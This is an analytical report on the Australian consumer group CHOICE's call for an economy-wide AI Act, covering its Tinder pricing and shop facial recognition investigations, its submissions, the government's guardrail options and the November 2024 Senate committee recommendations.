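# CHOICE's call for an Australian AI Act and the Senate inquiry into adopting AI

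## How CHOICE came to ask for an AI Act, 2020 to early 2024

CHOICE is Australia's leading consumer advocacy group. In August 2023 it asked the federal government for a single, economy-wide law on artificial intelligence (AI), with bans on some uses and a specialist regulator to enforce the rules. It later called this proposed law an AI Act. In November 2024 a Senate committee, the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, also recommended economy-wide AI legislation. CHOICE had reached its position independently, through investigations into a dating app's prices and into cameras in shops.

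CHOICE, whose legal name is the Australian Consumers' Association, is a not-for-profit company funded by its members. It tests products, publishes journalism and lobbies for consumers, and it takes no advertising or sponsorship. In 2022, Byron Kaye of Reuters described it as a routine contributor to government inquiries that credits itself with a part in many regulatory changes, including bans on risky financial products. CHOICE has an interest in the evidence it presents, because it designs its own surveys and investigations and then campaigns on the results. But it also publishes its methods, so its work is fairly easy to judge.

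In 2023 Australian regulators dealt with AI through general laws. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces the Australian Consumer Law, which prohibits misleading conduct and unfair contract terms, sets product safety rules and gives buyers certain guarantees. At the time, that law had no general ban on business practices that are unfair but not misleading. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner enforces the Privacy Act 1988, which governs how organisations handle personal information. The Act has stricter rules for "sensitive information", which includes biometric templates. A business may collect such information only where reasonably necessary and, with some exceptions, only with consent.

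### Did CHOICE make a submission to the Senate committee?

CHOICE is not among the 245 entries in the Senate committee's list of submissions, published in the Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*, although people sometimes describe its call for an AI Act as a submission to that committee. The list cannot rule CHOICE out completely, because one entry is confidential and nine others carry no name, but CHOICE habitually publishes its submissions and would have had little reason to hide this one.

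*Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Senate committee's final report, lists no witness from CHOICE at the committee's six public hearings. *Policy submissions, reports and complaints* (2024), CHOICE's list of its work that year, includes two submissions on AI, one to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and one to the Treasury, but none to the committee. It includes submissions to two other Senate inquiries, on home ownership and buy-now-pay-later credit, so a submission to the AI inquiry would probably have been listed too.

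CHOICE's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), a joint submission to the Treasury by six consumer organisations, lists the AI consultations in which consumer advocates had taken part but omits the Senate inquiry. One of the six, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, did make a submission to the inquiry, so the omission is weak evidence about whether the other five did. Digital Rights Watch's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2024), written for the same Treasury review, lists the group's own submission to the inquiry.

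The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN 2024) complained in its submission that no consumer group had funding to work on AI. This may partly explain why consumer groups had little presence at the inquiry, although CHOICE managed to make two other submissions on AI that year.

So CHOICE made no submission under its own name and sent no witness. It could have made the confidential submission, and other people may have cited its research to the senators. The documents in which it set out its proposals went to government departments. (A different body, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, published its final report in November 2026, as Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reported.)

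### Tinder's prices

The first of the two investigations looked at personalised pricing, which means charging people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. In early 2020 CHOICE hired a mystery shopping agency to find out what the dating app Tinder charged Australians for Tinder Plus, its paid tier. Sixty people signed up, took screenshots of the prices and recorded their profile details. The agency used quotas for gender, sexuality, location and age (18 to 29, 30 to 49, and 50 and over).

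CHOICE's *Tinder charges older people more* reports that people over 30 were quoted, on average, more than double the price quoted to people under 30. Prices for one month ranged from A$6.99 to A$16.71 for the younger group and from A$14.99 to A$34.37 for the older group. The lowest price was quoted to a queer woman under 30 in a city, and the highest, nearly five times as much, to a straight man over 50, also in a city. CHOICE saw no pattern that would explain the spread within each group. Tinder did not answer CHOICE's questions.

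Sixty shoppers are enough to detect a doubling in price but too few to show much else. Three age groups, two genders, two categories of sexuality and two kinds of location make 24 combinations, which leaves two or three people in each. The British consumer group Which? made the same criticism in *Tinder's unfair pricing algorithm exposed* (2022) and repeated the exercise with 199 shoppers. Later research has supported the age effect. CHOICE's *New research finds Tinder Plus price discrimination is a worldwide issue* reported that Consumers International, the worldwide federation of consumer groups, found higher prices for older users in five of the six countries it checked. People aged 30 to 49 paid 65.3% more on average than those aged 18 to 29.

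It is less clear whether this was a finding about AI. A company can charge everyone over 30 double with a one-line rule, and in 2015 Tinder did roughly that in the United States, charging younger users US$9.99 a month and older users US$19.99. CHOICE suspected, but could not show, that the unexplained variation came from an attempt to estimate what each individual would pay, which would take something more sophisticated.

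CHOICE's August 2020 complaint to the ACCC, *Tinder's discriminatory pricing practices and misuse of data* (2020), rested mainly on Tinder's failure to tell customers, in its terms of use or privacy policy, that their personal data might be used to set their price. The closest it came was a line on a linked help page about discounts "tailored to your profile". CHOICE argued that this omission was misleading conduct, and that terms so opaque were unfair contract terms. It also believed that Tinder was discriminating by age without the justification that the Age Discrimination Act 2004 requires.

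Near the end of the letter CHOICE conceded that the Australian Consumer Law might not be fit for the problems that online companies' use of data was creating, and suggested that laws against unfair practices would do better. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A ban on misleading conduct catches a seller that conceals how it sets prices. If the seller then announces in plain words that it charges by age, that part of the complaint falls away and the older customer still pays double. (In 2024, after investigations by European consumer authorities, Tinder agreed to stop pricing by age and to inform users of other personalisation, as CHOICE and its partners told the Treasury.)

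### Facial recognition in shops

The second investigation produced a much larger public reaction. Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a numerical template, or faceprint, and compares it with stored ones. To spot a few people who have caused trouble before, a shop has to scan everyone who walks in, and most of the later argument was about whether that is proportionate.

In April 2022 CHOICE read the privacy policies of 25 leading retailers and asked them whether they used facial recognition technology. Three appeared to use it, the discount department store Kmart, the hardware chain Bunnings and the appliance chain The Good Guys. CHOICE staff then visited some of the stores and found signs at the entrance at Kmart and Bunnings. In CHOICE's *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* (2022), its consumer data advocate, Kate Bower,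 called the signs small and easy to miss.

CHOICE had also surveyed 1,034 households in March and April. Of these, 76% did not know that retailers were using facial recognition, 83% thought shops should have to tell customers about it before they enter, and 65% worried that stores might build harmful profiles of them. When CHOICE asked which retailers used facial recognition, only 8% named Bunnings, 7% Kmart and 6% The Good Guys. Respondents who suspected a particular retailer mostly named the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths, which were not using it.

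CHOICE complained to the privacy regulator on 24 June 2022, nine days after the article. In *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys' use of facial recognition technology* (2022), it relied on two decisions the regulator had made in 2021 against the convenience chain 7-Eleven and the software company Clearview AI. CHOICE argued from these decisions that a faceprint is sensitive information even if the shop never learns the person's name, and that a shop "collects" it even if it keeps the image only briefly. Bunnings had publicly denied collecting anything, saying it did not retain the data. CHOICE pointed out that Bunnings' own privacy policy listed facial recognition images among the information it might collect.

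CHOICE argued that customers do not consent to a scan by walking past a sign, and that they have no real choice if they must be scanned to shop. It also argued that the scans were unnecessary because ordinary security cameras could deter theft with less intrusion. The retailers disagreed. Bunnings called CHOICE's account inaccurate and said that it used the system solely for safety and to prevent unlawful activity, that only specially trained staff had access, and that it never enrolled images of children. Kmart gave refund fraud as one of its reasons for scanning customers.

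The number of shoppers scanned by the three systems is unknown. Kaye reported that the chains had about 800 stores and A$25 billion in annual sales between them, but The Good Guys said it was running a trial in two stores, and Kmart and Bunnings said their systems were in "a small number" and "selected" stores respectively. CHOICE could identify only the retailers that disclosed their use of facial recognition in a reply or a privacy policy. Seventeen retailers later confirmed that they did not use it and had no plans to, according to CHOICE's *Don't want your faceprint captured*.

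The Good Guys paused its trial within days of the complaint, and by 12 July the regulator had opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart. CHOICE's *Woolworths, Coles, Aldi* (2022) recorded that both chains had paused their systems by 25 July.

That September CHOICE endorsed a model law on facial recognition from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The model law would class retail use as high-risk and make it illegal unless the privacy regulator granted an exemption. CHOICE was now asking for new legislation, but only on facial recognition.

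### The submission of August 2023

In June 2023 the industry department published a discussion paper on whether Australia needed new rules for AI. CHOICE made its wider request in its August reply, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023), a short document with eight recommendations.

The first was the economy-wide law. CHOICE argued that sector-by-sector rules would be piecemeal, might miss AI in emerging fields such as health and financial technology, and would encourage firms to design their products to fall outside the law for a given sector. It did not trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and cited Uber's knowingly illegal launch in Australia as one reason. CHOICE's models for the law were Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and the EU AI Act, both still proposals at the time.

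Under the second recommendation, the law would sort uses of AI by risk. Existing laws alone would cover some low-risk uses, while the new law would restrict high-risk uses and prohibit certain harmful uses. CHOICE's one example of a use to ban came from the European draft, which would outlaw "subliminal techniques" that cause physical and psychological harm. CHOICE did not provide a list of uses to ban or a test for separating high risk from low risk.

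Third came a set of consumer rights, which CHOICE phrased as five requirements on AI systems:

- Safe: consumers can use the system without harm.
- Fair: the system is free from unlawful discrimination.
- Reliable: developers and operators monitor it regularly for accuracy.
- Transparent: people know when and how a product uses AI, and can give or withdraw consent.
- Accountable: high-risk systems have human oversight and a person who answers for them, and consumers can get compensation for damage.

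CHOICE drew these from Australia's AI Ethics Principles and from the US standards institute's list of features of trustworthy AI. Both are voluntary, so the new part of CHOICE's proposal was giving them legal force. Requiring consent goes much further than requiring disclosure, and CHOICE did not work through what a bank or a shop would have to do for a customer who refused.

The fourth recommendation was a legal definition of AI broad enough to cover later technology. The fifth concerned existing laws. CHOICE wanted to add a general safety provision to the Australian Consumer Law, which would require businesses to make sure products are safe before selling them. It also wanted the law to prohibit unfair trading, which it had hinted at in the Tinder letter. Finally, it wanted a privacy law requiring businesses to collect and use personal data in ways that are fair and reasonable.

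The rest dealt with enforcement. An AI Commissioner, perhaps within the ACCC, would investigate, issue infringement notices and seek civil and criminal penalties. Operators of high-risk systems would send the commissioner an assessment of the risks and what they had done about them, and details would go on a public register. A digital ombudsman, which the ACCC had already recommended, would take complaints from people unsure whether their problem fell under privacy, discrimination or consumer law.

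The commissioner would also be able to remove harmful products from the market. CHOICE modelled this on a power of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, which can temporarily ban a financial or credit product that "has resulted, will result or is likely to result in significant consumer detriment". ASIC can therefore act on likely harm without waiting for a breach of a specific rule. In the submission, CHOICE said the commissioner would step in where AI systems "are causing harm". By March 2024, in *Australians want AI regulation, but the government is falling short* (2024), it was describing a power to remove products before they reached the market. ASIC's wording could cover both versions, but a regulator needs far more information about products to act before their release than to respond to complaints.

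In 2023 CHOICE named facial recognition as a high-risk technology and suggested it might need its own law alongside the general AI law. It did not call for an outright ban until October 2024.

The two investigations only partly fit this programme. In *This is what Australia needs to do to regulate AI* (2023), an opinion piece that followed the submission, CHOICE cited facial recognition in shops and automated pricing that charges older people more as examples of harm from AI. Yet in both cases it had accused companies of breaking existing laws. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that Australia needed firmer enforcement, or a few amendments, and no AI Act. CHOICE wanted existing regulators to act at once where they could, and a new law to deal with features of AI that general laws handle badly. The Tinder case is the better evidence for the new law, because there CHOICE had admitted that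 existing law might not fit. However, the remedy it proposed at the time was a ban on unfair trading, which would apply with or without AI.

### The survey of January 2024

In its interim response in January 2024, the government promised a voluntary safety standard and a temporary expert group to consider mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. It left low-risk and medium-risk uses to existing laws. Bower said that regulating only the highest level of risk was "not going to cut it". CHOICE's scheme would also have left some low-risk uses to existing laws, so its disagreement with the government was mainly about medium-risk uses.

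To back its position CHOICE had a new survey. Between 16 January and 5 February 2024, 1,058 households answered online, with quotas for age, gender and location and weighting to match the census. CHOICE published these results over the course of the year:

| Statement, in paraphrase | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Businesses should let customers speak to a person if unhappy with an AI decision | 80% |
| Businesses should have to ensure AI is fair and safe before release | 78% |
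| Government should make businesses assess AI risks before release | 77% |
| Government should make businesses prevent AI risks before release | 75% |
| Businesses should have processes to stop chatbots promoting harmful content | 75% |
| Government should have an independent third party assess the risks before release | 69% |

The wording of the statements is a bigger worry than sampling error. A random sample of this size would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and a majority this large would remain even if an online panel were somewhat less accurate. But each statement proposes a protection without mentioning that it might raise prices, delay products or keep some out of Australia. People also tend to agree with survey statements, and few would say they favour unsafe AI. The lower figure for independent assessment suggests that some respondents weighed the proposals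 rather than agreeing to everything.

The results are decent evidence that most Australians expect somebody to check AI products before release and think the government should insist on it. CHOICE read more into them when Bower presented the 69% as support for outside assessment "such as through an AI regulator". The statement did not mention a regulator, and none of the six gave people a choice between an AI Act and stronger versions of the laws Australia already had.

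## The AI Act that CHOICE proposed in late 2024

In September 2024 the industry department published a plan for compulsory rules on high-risk AI and asked for comments. CHOICE replied on 4 October, asking for an AI Act with a commissioner to enforce it and a list of banned uses. On 19 November it joined five other consumer groups in a submission to the Treasury on changes to the Australian Consumer Law. Only the November submission mentions personalised pricing, which CHOICE had first investigated in 2020.

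### The government's proposals paper

The department's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) covered which AI systems are high-risk, what the businesses behind them should have to do, and what kind of law should require it. The department took comments from 5 September to 4 October and had published 275 submissions by 17 October, as Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis noted in *Taking responsibility* (2024).

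To decide whether a system is high-risk, an organisation would consider the harm that its intended and foreseeable uses could do to:

- a person's human rights
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
- a person's legal position, reputation or similarly important interests
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

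It would also weigh how severe and widespread the harm could be. For example, the department thought software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would be high-risk, while software that fills in payroll details from attendance records would not.

These principles work less well for general-purpose AI, which people can use for many tasks, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to every general-purpose model, but asked whether a narrower test, such as a threshold of computing power, would be enough. It proposed no bans, but it described some of those in the EU AI Act and asked whether Australia should have any.

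Under the ten guardrails, organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process
2. identify and reduce risks
3. secure the system and manage the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure people can oversee it and step in
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, when it affects a decision about them, and when it has generated content
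7. let affected people challenge its use or its results
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. assess and certify their compliance, first before release and then periodically.

The department offered three ways to make these duties law. Option 1 was to write them into existing laws, sector by sector. Businesses and regulators already know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But regulators might apply the guardrails inconsistently or give them low priority. They could impose duties before release only where existing law already allowed that, as it does for medicines.

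Option 2 was a framework law that would define high-risk AI and the guardrails in one place. Nobody could enforce the guardrails until other laws referred to them. Existing regulators would then enforce them with their current powers and penalties. The definitions would be consistent, but the guardrails might still not apply to developers, because many existing laws cover only the businesses that use AI.

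Option 3 was an AI Act with its own enforcement system and an independent regulator, either a new body or an existing one with a wider role. The department would consider letting existing laws take precedence where they already gave equal or better protection. It thought this option would be the most consistent and would reach developers, but it worried about duplicated duties, poor coordination between regulators, and the time and money needed to get a regulator running.

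### What CHOICE asked for

CHOICE's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) is a nine-page reply that mostly agrees with the department. CHOICE preferred to define high-risk AI by principles instead of a fixed list because principles were more likely to cover new uses. It wanted the principles to mention risks to First Nations people and refer to Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Australia has no national human rights charter, and CHOICE thought that putting the ethics principles into law might partly serve the same purpose.

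CHOICE also agreed that all general-purpose AI should count as high-risk, without arguing the point. It wrote of general-purpose "systems", where the department had mostly written of "models", and this difference could lead to quite different laws. In the department's terms, GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. If only the model is high-risk, its developer would do most of the work of complying. If every system built on it is also high-risk, even a small business that adds a harmless chatbot to its website could have to meet the deployer's share of the guardrails.

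CHOICE wanted a separate "unacceptable risk" category for uses that should be illegal, and it preferred to define this category with a list. Governments, departments, regulators or "other key decision makers" could add or remove uses after consultation. CHOICE did not say which of them should make the final decision. This would matter a lot to businesses, because a regulator with this power could outlaw a product without going back to Parliament.

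CHOICE accepted all ten guardrails for developers and deployers, and asked for examples under each to make the duties clearer. It wanted companies to assign responsibility for AI at governance level, and argued that they should not be able to defend themselves by saying the AI had acted autonomously. It cited the partnership between I-MED, a radiology company, and harrison.ai, which develops medical AI, as an example of unclear responsibility. The partnership had faced problems over patient consent.

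CHOICE also asked for an explicit duty to consider suspending or terminating a high-risk system, but set no threshold at which a company would have to do so. The department had already suggested, under the second guardrail, that an organisation facing very severe risks might need to reconsider deployment. CHOICE would extend this to systems already in use and require the organisation to justify their continued use to regulators and the public.

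The department had left open whether developers, outside bodies or the government would carry out the assessments under the tenth guardrail. CHOICE cited its survey's support for independent assessment in its introduction, but did not take the chance to ask for it in any of its nine recommendations.

CHOICE's proposal for an AI Commissioner had changed a little since 2023, when it suggested that the office might sit within the ACCC. CHOICE now wanted a standalone body with civil and criminal penalty powers and, "where appropriate", the power to make rules. It did not say which breaches should be crimes, how large the fines should be or what the office would cost. It also did not repeat its request for a power to take harmful products off the market, though its phrase "a full range of regulatory powers" might cover this.

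Finally, CHOICE again asked for a digital ombudsman, which would take complaints about AI and other digital products and pass them on to other bodies where appropriate.

### The case for Option 3

CHOICE's best argument for a new Act is that the other options would leave gaps. Under Option 1, banks, shops and clinics that bought the same model would answer to different regulators, and perhaps none of those regulators would have power over the model's developer. CHOICE added that new kinds of business may not clearly belong to any sector. Option 2 has a similar weakness, because a framework law applies only as far as the laws that refer to it. The department's own analysis supports CHOICE on this. Parliament could also regulate developers without an AI Act. In November CHOICE and its partners proposed a general safety provision in the Australian Consumer Law that would apply to the whole AI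 supply chain.

The argument about speed is weaker. CHOICE warned that amending laws one by one would be slow and would leave people protected in some markets but not others, but a single law can also be slow. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and in 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

CHOICE also said that one Act would simplify the rules for businesses and consumers, as long as the drafting avoided duplication. European legislators have since found this difficult. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged a compliance burden "heavier than expected" in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act. They attributed the burden to delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision, and allowed the European Commission to limit some duties where product safety laws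 already give equivalent protection. The Australian department had planned for such overlap from the start, so an Australian Act might have avoided some of these problems, though probably not the wait for standards.

CHOICE cited Australia's laws on therapeutic goods, civil aviation, insurance and gene technology as precedents. These laws show that Australia is used to regulating risky products and activities in advance. But the laws on therapeutic goods, aviation and insurance each govern one industry, which makes them better precedents for Option 1. The Gene Technology Act 2000 is the closest match because it regulates a technology.

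CHOICE again pointed to the EU AI Act and to Canada's proposed law. The Consumer Policy Research Centre (CPRC), a consumer think tank, also made a submission on 4 October. Its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) argued that the European and Canadian schemes complement privacy, unfair trading and product safety rules that Australia lacked or had let fall behind. CPRC concluded that an AI Act would not work without reform of those laws. CHOICE asked for the same reforms alongside its Act, so the two groups disagreed little in practice.

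### Banned uses in CHOICE's list and in Europe

CHOICE said a banned category would align Australia with Article 5 of the EU AI Act. It gave three examples of what the category might include and said the list was not exhaustive. The table compares them with the current Article 5, as published in *Prohibited AI Practices*.

| CHOICE's example | Nearest bans in Article 5 |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition technology | Live remote identification in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions; building face databases by untargeted scraping; using biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions |
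| Social scoring to deny services or discriminate against consumers | Scoring people over time on behaviour or personality, if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Intentionally manipulative AI, particularly if aimed at vulnerable people | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploitation of age, disability or hardship, that materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm |

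The largest difference is on facial recognition. CHOICE's entry has no limits, so taken literally it would ban unlocking a phone with your face, which the department had given as an example of a use that need not be high-risk. CHOICE is very unlikely to have meant that, but it did not say which uses of facial recognition it wanted to ban.

The European ban on live biometric identification, in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, covers only law enforcement. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police cameras in a shopping mall that look for wanted people. Police may still use such systems to find missing persons, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes, normally with prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The ban does not stop shops from scanning customers for their own purposes,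 the practice CHOICE had campaigned against since 2022, though the EU treats remote biometric identification as high-risk and its data protection law also applies.

CHOICE's version of the social scoring ban depends on what happens to the consumer, and it doesn't define "social". A bank that refuses a loan because of a poor credit score is denying a service on the basis of a score, so the ban could cover it. The EU deals with this by asking whether the treatment is unrelated to the original data or out of proportion to the behaviour, and it classes credit scoring as high-risk. An Australian ban would need a similar test.

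CHOICE's wording on manipulation is wider than the EU's because it does not require significant harm, but narrower because it requires intent. The EU ban can apply where a system merely has the effect of distorting people's behaviour, although its techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". CPRC objected even to the word "purposefully", because regulators would have to prove what a company had intended instead of dealing with the harm.

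CPRC also had a better proposal on facial recognition. It would ban real-time biometric identification and the use of biometric identification to categorise people. People could still unlock their phones with their faces, but the ban would cover shops because CPRC did not limit it to police.

CHOICE was right that a banned category would follow the European structure, but its facial recognition ban would have gone well beyond European law. Australia can reasonably be stricter than Europe, but CHOICE needed to argue for that instead of relying on alignment. In an early presentation published by the Council of the EU, European officials described their own bans as "deliberately narrow" so as to remain proportionate and not hinder innovation.

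The case for a list that can change has become stronger since then. In 2026 the EU amended its law to ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council explained that such systems had come into widespread use after the original law passed. The amending law set 2 December 2026 as the start date for the bans, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A regulator with the powers CHOICE had in mind could have added the bans faster, without needing an amending law, but with less scrutiny from elected members.

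### The joint submission to the Treasury

The Treasury was reviewing whether the Australian Consumer Law was adequate for AI. CHOICE made a joint submission to the review with CPRC, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, the Financial Rights Legal Centre, the Justice and Equity Centre and the Consumer Action Law Centre. Most of the submission's ten recommendations would change general consumer law, which applies whether or not a business uses AI.

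The groups wanted two main additions, a prohibition on unfair trading and a general safety provision, both of which CHOICE had requested in 2023. The prohibition, which the government had already announced, would cover the whole economy. The groups wanted it to stop businesses from, for example, using AI to set discriminatory or unfair prices or forcing customers to deal with a chatbot. The safety provision would resemble Britain's. The groups wanted its definition of "safe" to cover more than physical injury, so that it would also apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. They saw both additions as a way to cover cases that privacy law or the future guardrails might miss.

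The groups also found problems in the existing law. Australia's product safety rules apply only to "goods", and it is often unclear whether AI software is a good or a service. The consumer guarantees entitle buyers to a remedy when a product fails, but they do not mention software updates, and the ACCC could not take businesses to court for ignoring the guarantees. The groups asked for changes on each point, and for an ACCC study of how businesses use AI.

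The groups listed personalised pricing and dynamic pricing (changing prices as conditions such as demand change) among the AI practices that may harm consumers. They said algorithms had made both practices easier, and that both could raise costs and discriminate against groups of customers. In October, CPRC had given the hypothetical example of a supermarket that sets online prices using data about each customer's behaviour elsewhere on the internet, so that people on very low incomes who rarely shop online pay more for essentials. CPRC said this was not illegal in Australia but that a well-designed unfair trading prohibition could prevent it.

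### A shop that scans every face

If Parliament adopted CHOICE's October list as written, a shop would break the AI Act by scanning the faces of everyone who enters and comparing them with a watchlist of people who have caused trouble before. The AI Commissioner could seek civil or criminal penalties against the shop. The scanning would end, but customers would not automatically get any money, because the October submission does not mention a right for individuals to sue.

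If Parliament limited the ban to police use, as Europe does, the rules for high-risk systems could still apply to shops. The department said that whether a retailer's facial recognition system is high-risk would depend on how the retailer used the results. A system would presumably qualify if the shop used it to turn people away or report them to the police. The software developer would then have to test its accuracy across different social groups. The department cited a 2019 study in which a system falsely matched African American faces up to 100 times more often than Caucasian faces. The shop would have to tell customers about the system, have staff who could overrule it, and handle complaints. A wrongly matched customer could ask a person to review the decision.

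None of the ten guardrails requires consent, though, so a shop could comply with all of them and keep scanning everybody. The Privacy Act might stop it, either through its existing consent rule or through the fair and reasonable test that CHOICE wanted to add, which would directly address whether the scanning is proportionate. The privacy regulator, not the AI Commissioner, would enforce both.

The customer would go to the digital ombudsman for compensation. In October CHOICE described the ombudsman as an office that would refer complaints to other bodies. In November CHOICE and its partners proposed giving it power to demand information from businesses and decide on remedies and compensation. That would help someone the shop had wrongly thrown out. It is less clear what the ombudsman would award a shopper who complained only about being scanned.

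### An app that charges older users more

Nothing on CHOICE's list of bans would stop a dating app from charging people over 30 twice as much. Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, but only where the system materially distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An expensive subscription would probably not meet that test.

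The AI Act might not apply. The department defined an AI system as one that "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A fixed rule that doubles the price at 30 does not infer anything, so the company could probably avoid the Act by using simpler software.

If an AI model sets the prices, the app could be high-risk, since Australian human rights law covers age discrimination. But the department would also weigh severity, and an overpriced dating subscription is a fairly small harm to each user. Foreign approaches differ. Canada's bill listed AI that determines the cost of a service to an individual, while the EU's high-risk list mentions pricing only for life and health insurance. Even if the app were high-risk, the guardrails would mainly give users an explanation and a way to complain. The company could disclose its age pricing and keep using it, as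 it could under a ban on misleading conduct.

The unfair trading prohibition is the rule that fits this case, and it would apply whatever software the company used. The ACCC would enforce it, and the groups wanted a full range of penalties and remedies to be available. Deciding what is unfair would be difficult. Many people accept cheaper tickets for students and pensioners, which are also prices based on age or status, and the joint submission offers no test for distinguishing them from the app's prices.

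Under the November version of the proposal, an older user who wanted a refund could complain to the digital ombudsman. The ombudsman's power to demand information would be especially useful here, because customers see only their own price and can't easily find out what others pay.

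## What the Senate committee recommended in November 2024

A week after CHOICE and its partners wrote to the Treasury, the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence published its final report, which recommended the same kind of AI Act that CHOICE wanted. Like CHOICE, the committee wanted all general-purpose models to count as high-risk. It did not recommend banning any use of AI, and none of its 13 recommendations deals with facial recognition in shops or personalised pricing.

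### The inquiry

The Senate set up the committee on 26 March 2024 to look into the "opportunities and impacts" of AI for Australia. The first chapter of the report, the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background* (2024), lists the terms of reference, which covered trends in AI, its risks and harms, other countries' approaches to those risks, beneficial uses, growing a responsible AI industry, threats to democracy, and environmental effects. They did not mention consumer protection, though senators could have considered it under risks and harms.

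The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence had six members when it reported. Tony Sheldon, the chair, and Lisa Darmanin were from Labor, which was in government. David Shoebridge, the deputy chair, was from the Greens, and David Pocock was an independent. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds were from the Coalition, then the conservative opposition.

The committee held five hearings in Canberra and one in Sydney between 20 May and 11 September. In October it published an interim report on AI in elections. The Senate had moved the deadline for the final report from 19 September to 26 November so that the committee could see whether generative AI affected the US election. The committee concluded that AI had apparently made no significant difference.

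Sources differ by a day on when the committee tabled its final report. The International Publishers Association's *Australian Senate committee recommends action on AI* gives 26 November as the end of the inquiry, while Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024), a news story from 27 November, says the report was tabled that day. The earlier date is slightly more likely, because the committee would have needed the Senate's permission to report late.

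### An AI Act in line with Option 3

In Recommendation 1, the committee asked the government for a separate, economy-wide Act on high-risk AI, as in Option 3 of the industry department's proposals paper. It gave its reasons in the report's second chapter, *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*. Witnesses broadly agreed that the rules should depend on risk, with strict duties for dangerous uses and little interference with other uses. They disagreed about whether those duties belonged in a new Act.

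The committee rejected Option 1, which would add the guardrails to existing laws sector by sector, because it expected "siloed, inconsistent regulation" that would make existing gaps worse. It saw merit in both Option 2, the framework law, and Option 3, an AI Act. It chose Option 3 because it feared that the government would reform some areas first and leave people unprotected in others, and that Parliament would have to keep updating many Acts as the technology changed. With an AI Act in place, Parliament could still amend other laws, such as those on work health and safety, to address particular problems.

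These are good reasons to reject Option 1, but they don't show which of the other two is better. Option 2, a framework law, would also keep the guardrails and the definition of high-risk AI in one place, so Parliament could update them once. When the committee compared the options, it did not use the department's stronger objection to Option 2, that the guardrails might not apply to developers.

The committee also argued that an AI Act would fit with what the EU, Canada, the UK and the US were doing or planned to do. Its survey of foreign law only partly supports this. The EU had an AI Act in force, but Canada's bill was still before the House of Commons. Britain had relied on existing regulators and voluntary measures, although its new government had announced an AI bill in July. The US had a presidential order that leaned towards guidelines and technical standards, and the committee singled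 out one state, Colorado, in its comparison.

### Which AI would count as high-risk

In Recommendation 2, the committee proposed defining high-risk uses by principles, with a list of examples that the government could add to. It thought a list alone might miss dangerous uses, especially as the technology was changing quickly, and that principles alone would create uncertainty. The Law Council of Australia and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body, had supported combining the two.

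Recommendation 3 would put general-purpose models, including large language models, on that list. The committee had questioned Amazon, Google and Meta about their training data and was unhappy with the answers. Meta confirmed that it had used public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, but did not answer when senators asked about private messages on Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee listed 28 Google products and asked the company which of them had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained its models only on publicly available data, and referred the senators to its privacy policy. The committee also cited a Stanford University transparency index, which in May 2024 gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a score of 49 out of 100, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

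The committee's other reasons included the companies' market power, their use of copyrighted and personal material without permission, and the wide range of things the models could do. Some companies had objected that the guardrails would be burdensome. The committee answered that any firm with the resources to develop such a model could afford to comply.

Much of this is a complaint about three companies, but the rule would apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, including those that are more open or have less money. Evasive answers about training data are a good reason to require disclosure, but weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The committee gave a better reason elsewhere in the chapter, where it noted that the most advanced models might be able to design chemical weapons. That would support a narrower rule for the most capable models, perhaps using the computing power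 threshold that the department had asked for views on.

### The other ten recommendations

The Australian Senate's *Final report* (2024) gives the full list. Recommendations 4 to 13 cover five subjects:

- AI industry (4): keep increasing support for Australia's own AI capability, with a focus on the country's existing strengths and First Nations perspectives.
- Work (5 to 7): make sure that high-risk AI includes AI that affects people's rights at work, extend work health and safety law to the risks of AI, and consult workers and employers about further rules.
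- Creative industries (8 to 10): keep consulting creators about the "unprecedented theft" of their work, make developers disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on, and urgently consider how to pay creators for commercial AI output based on those works.
- Automated decisions (11 and 12): let people ask how a computer reached a decision that seriously affects them, and set up a legal framework and a monitoring body for automated decisions in government services.
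- Infrastructure (13): coordinate the growth of AI infrastructure so that it is sustainable and in the national interest.

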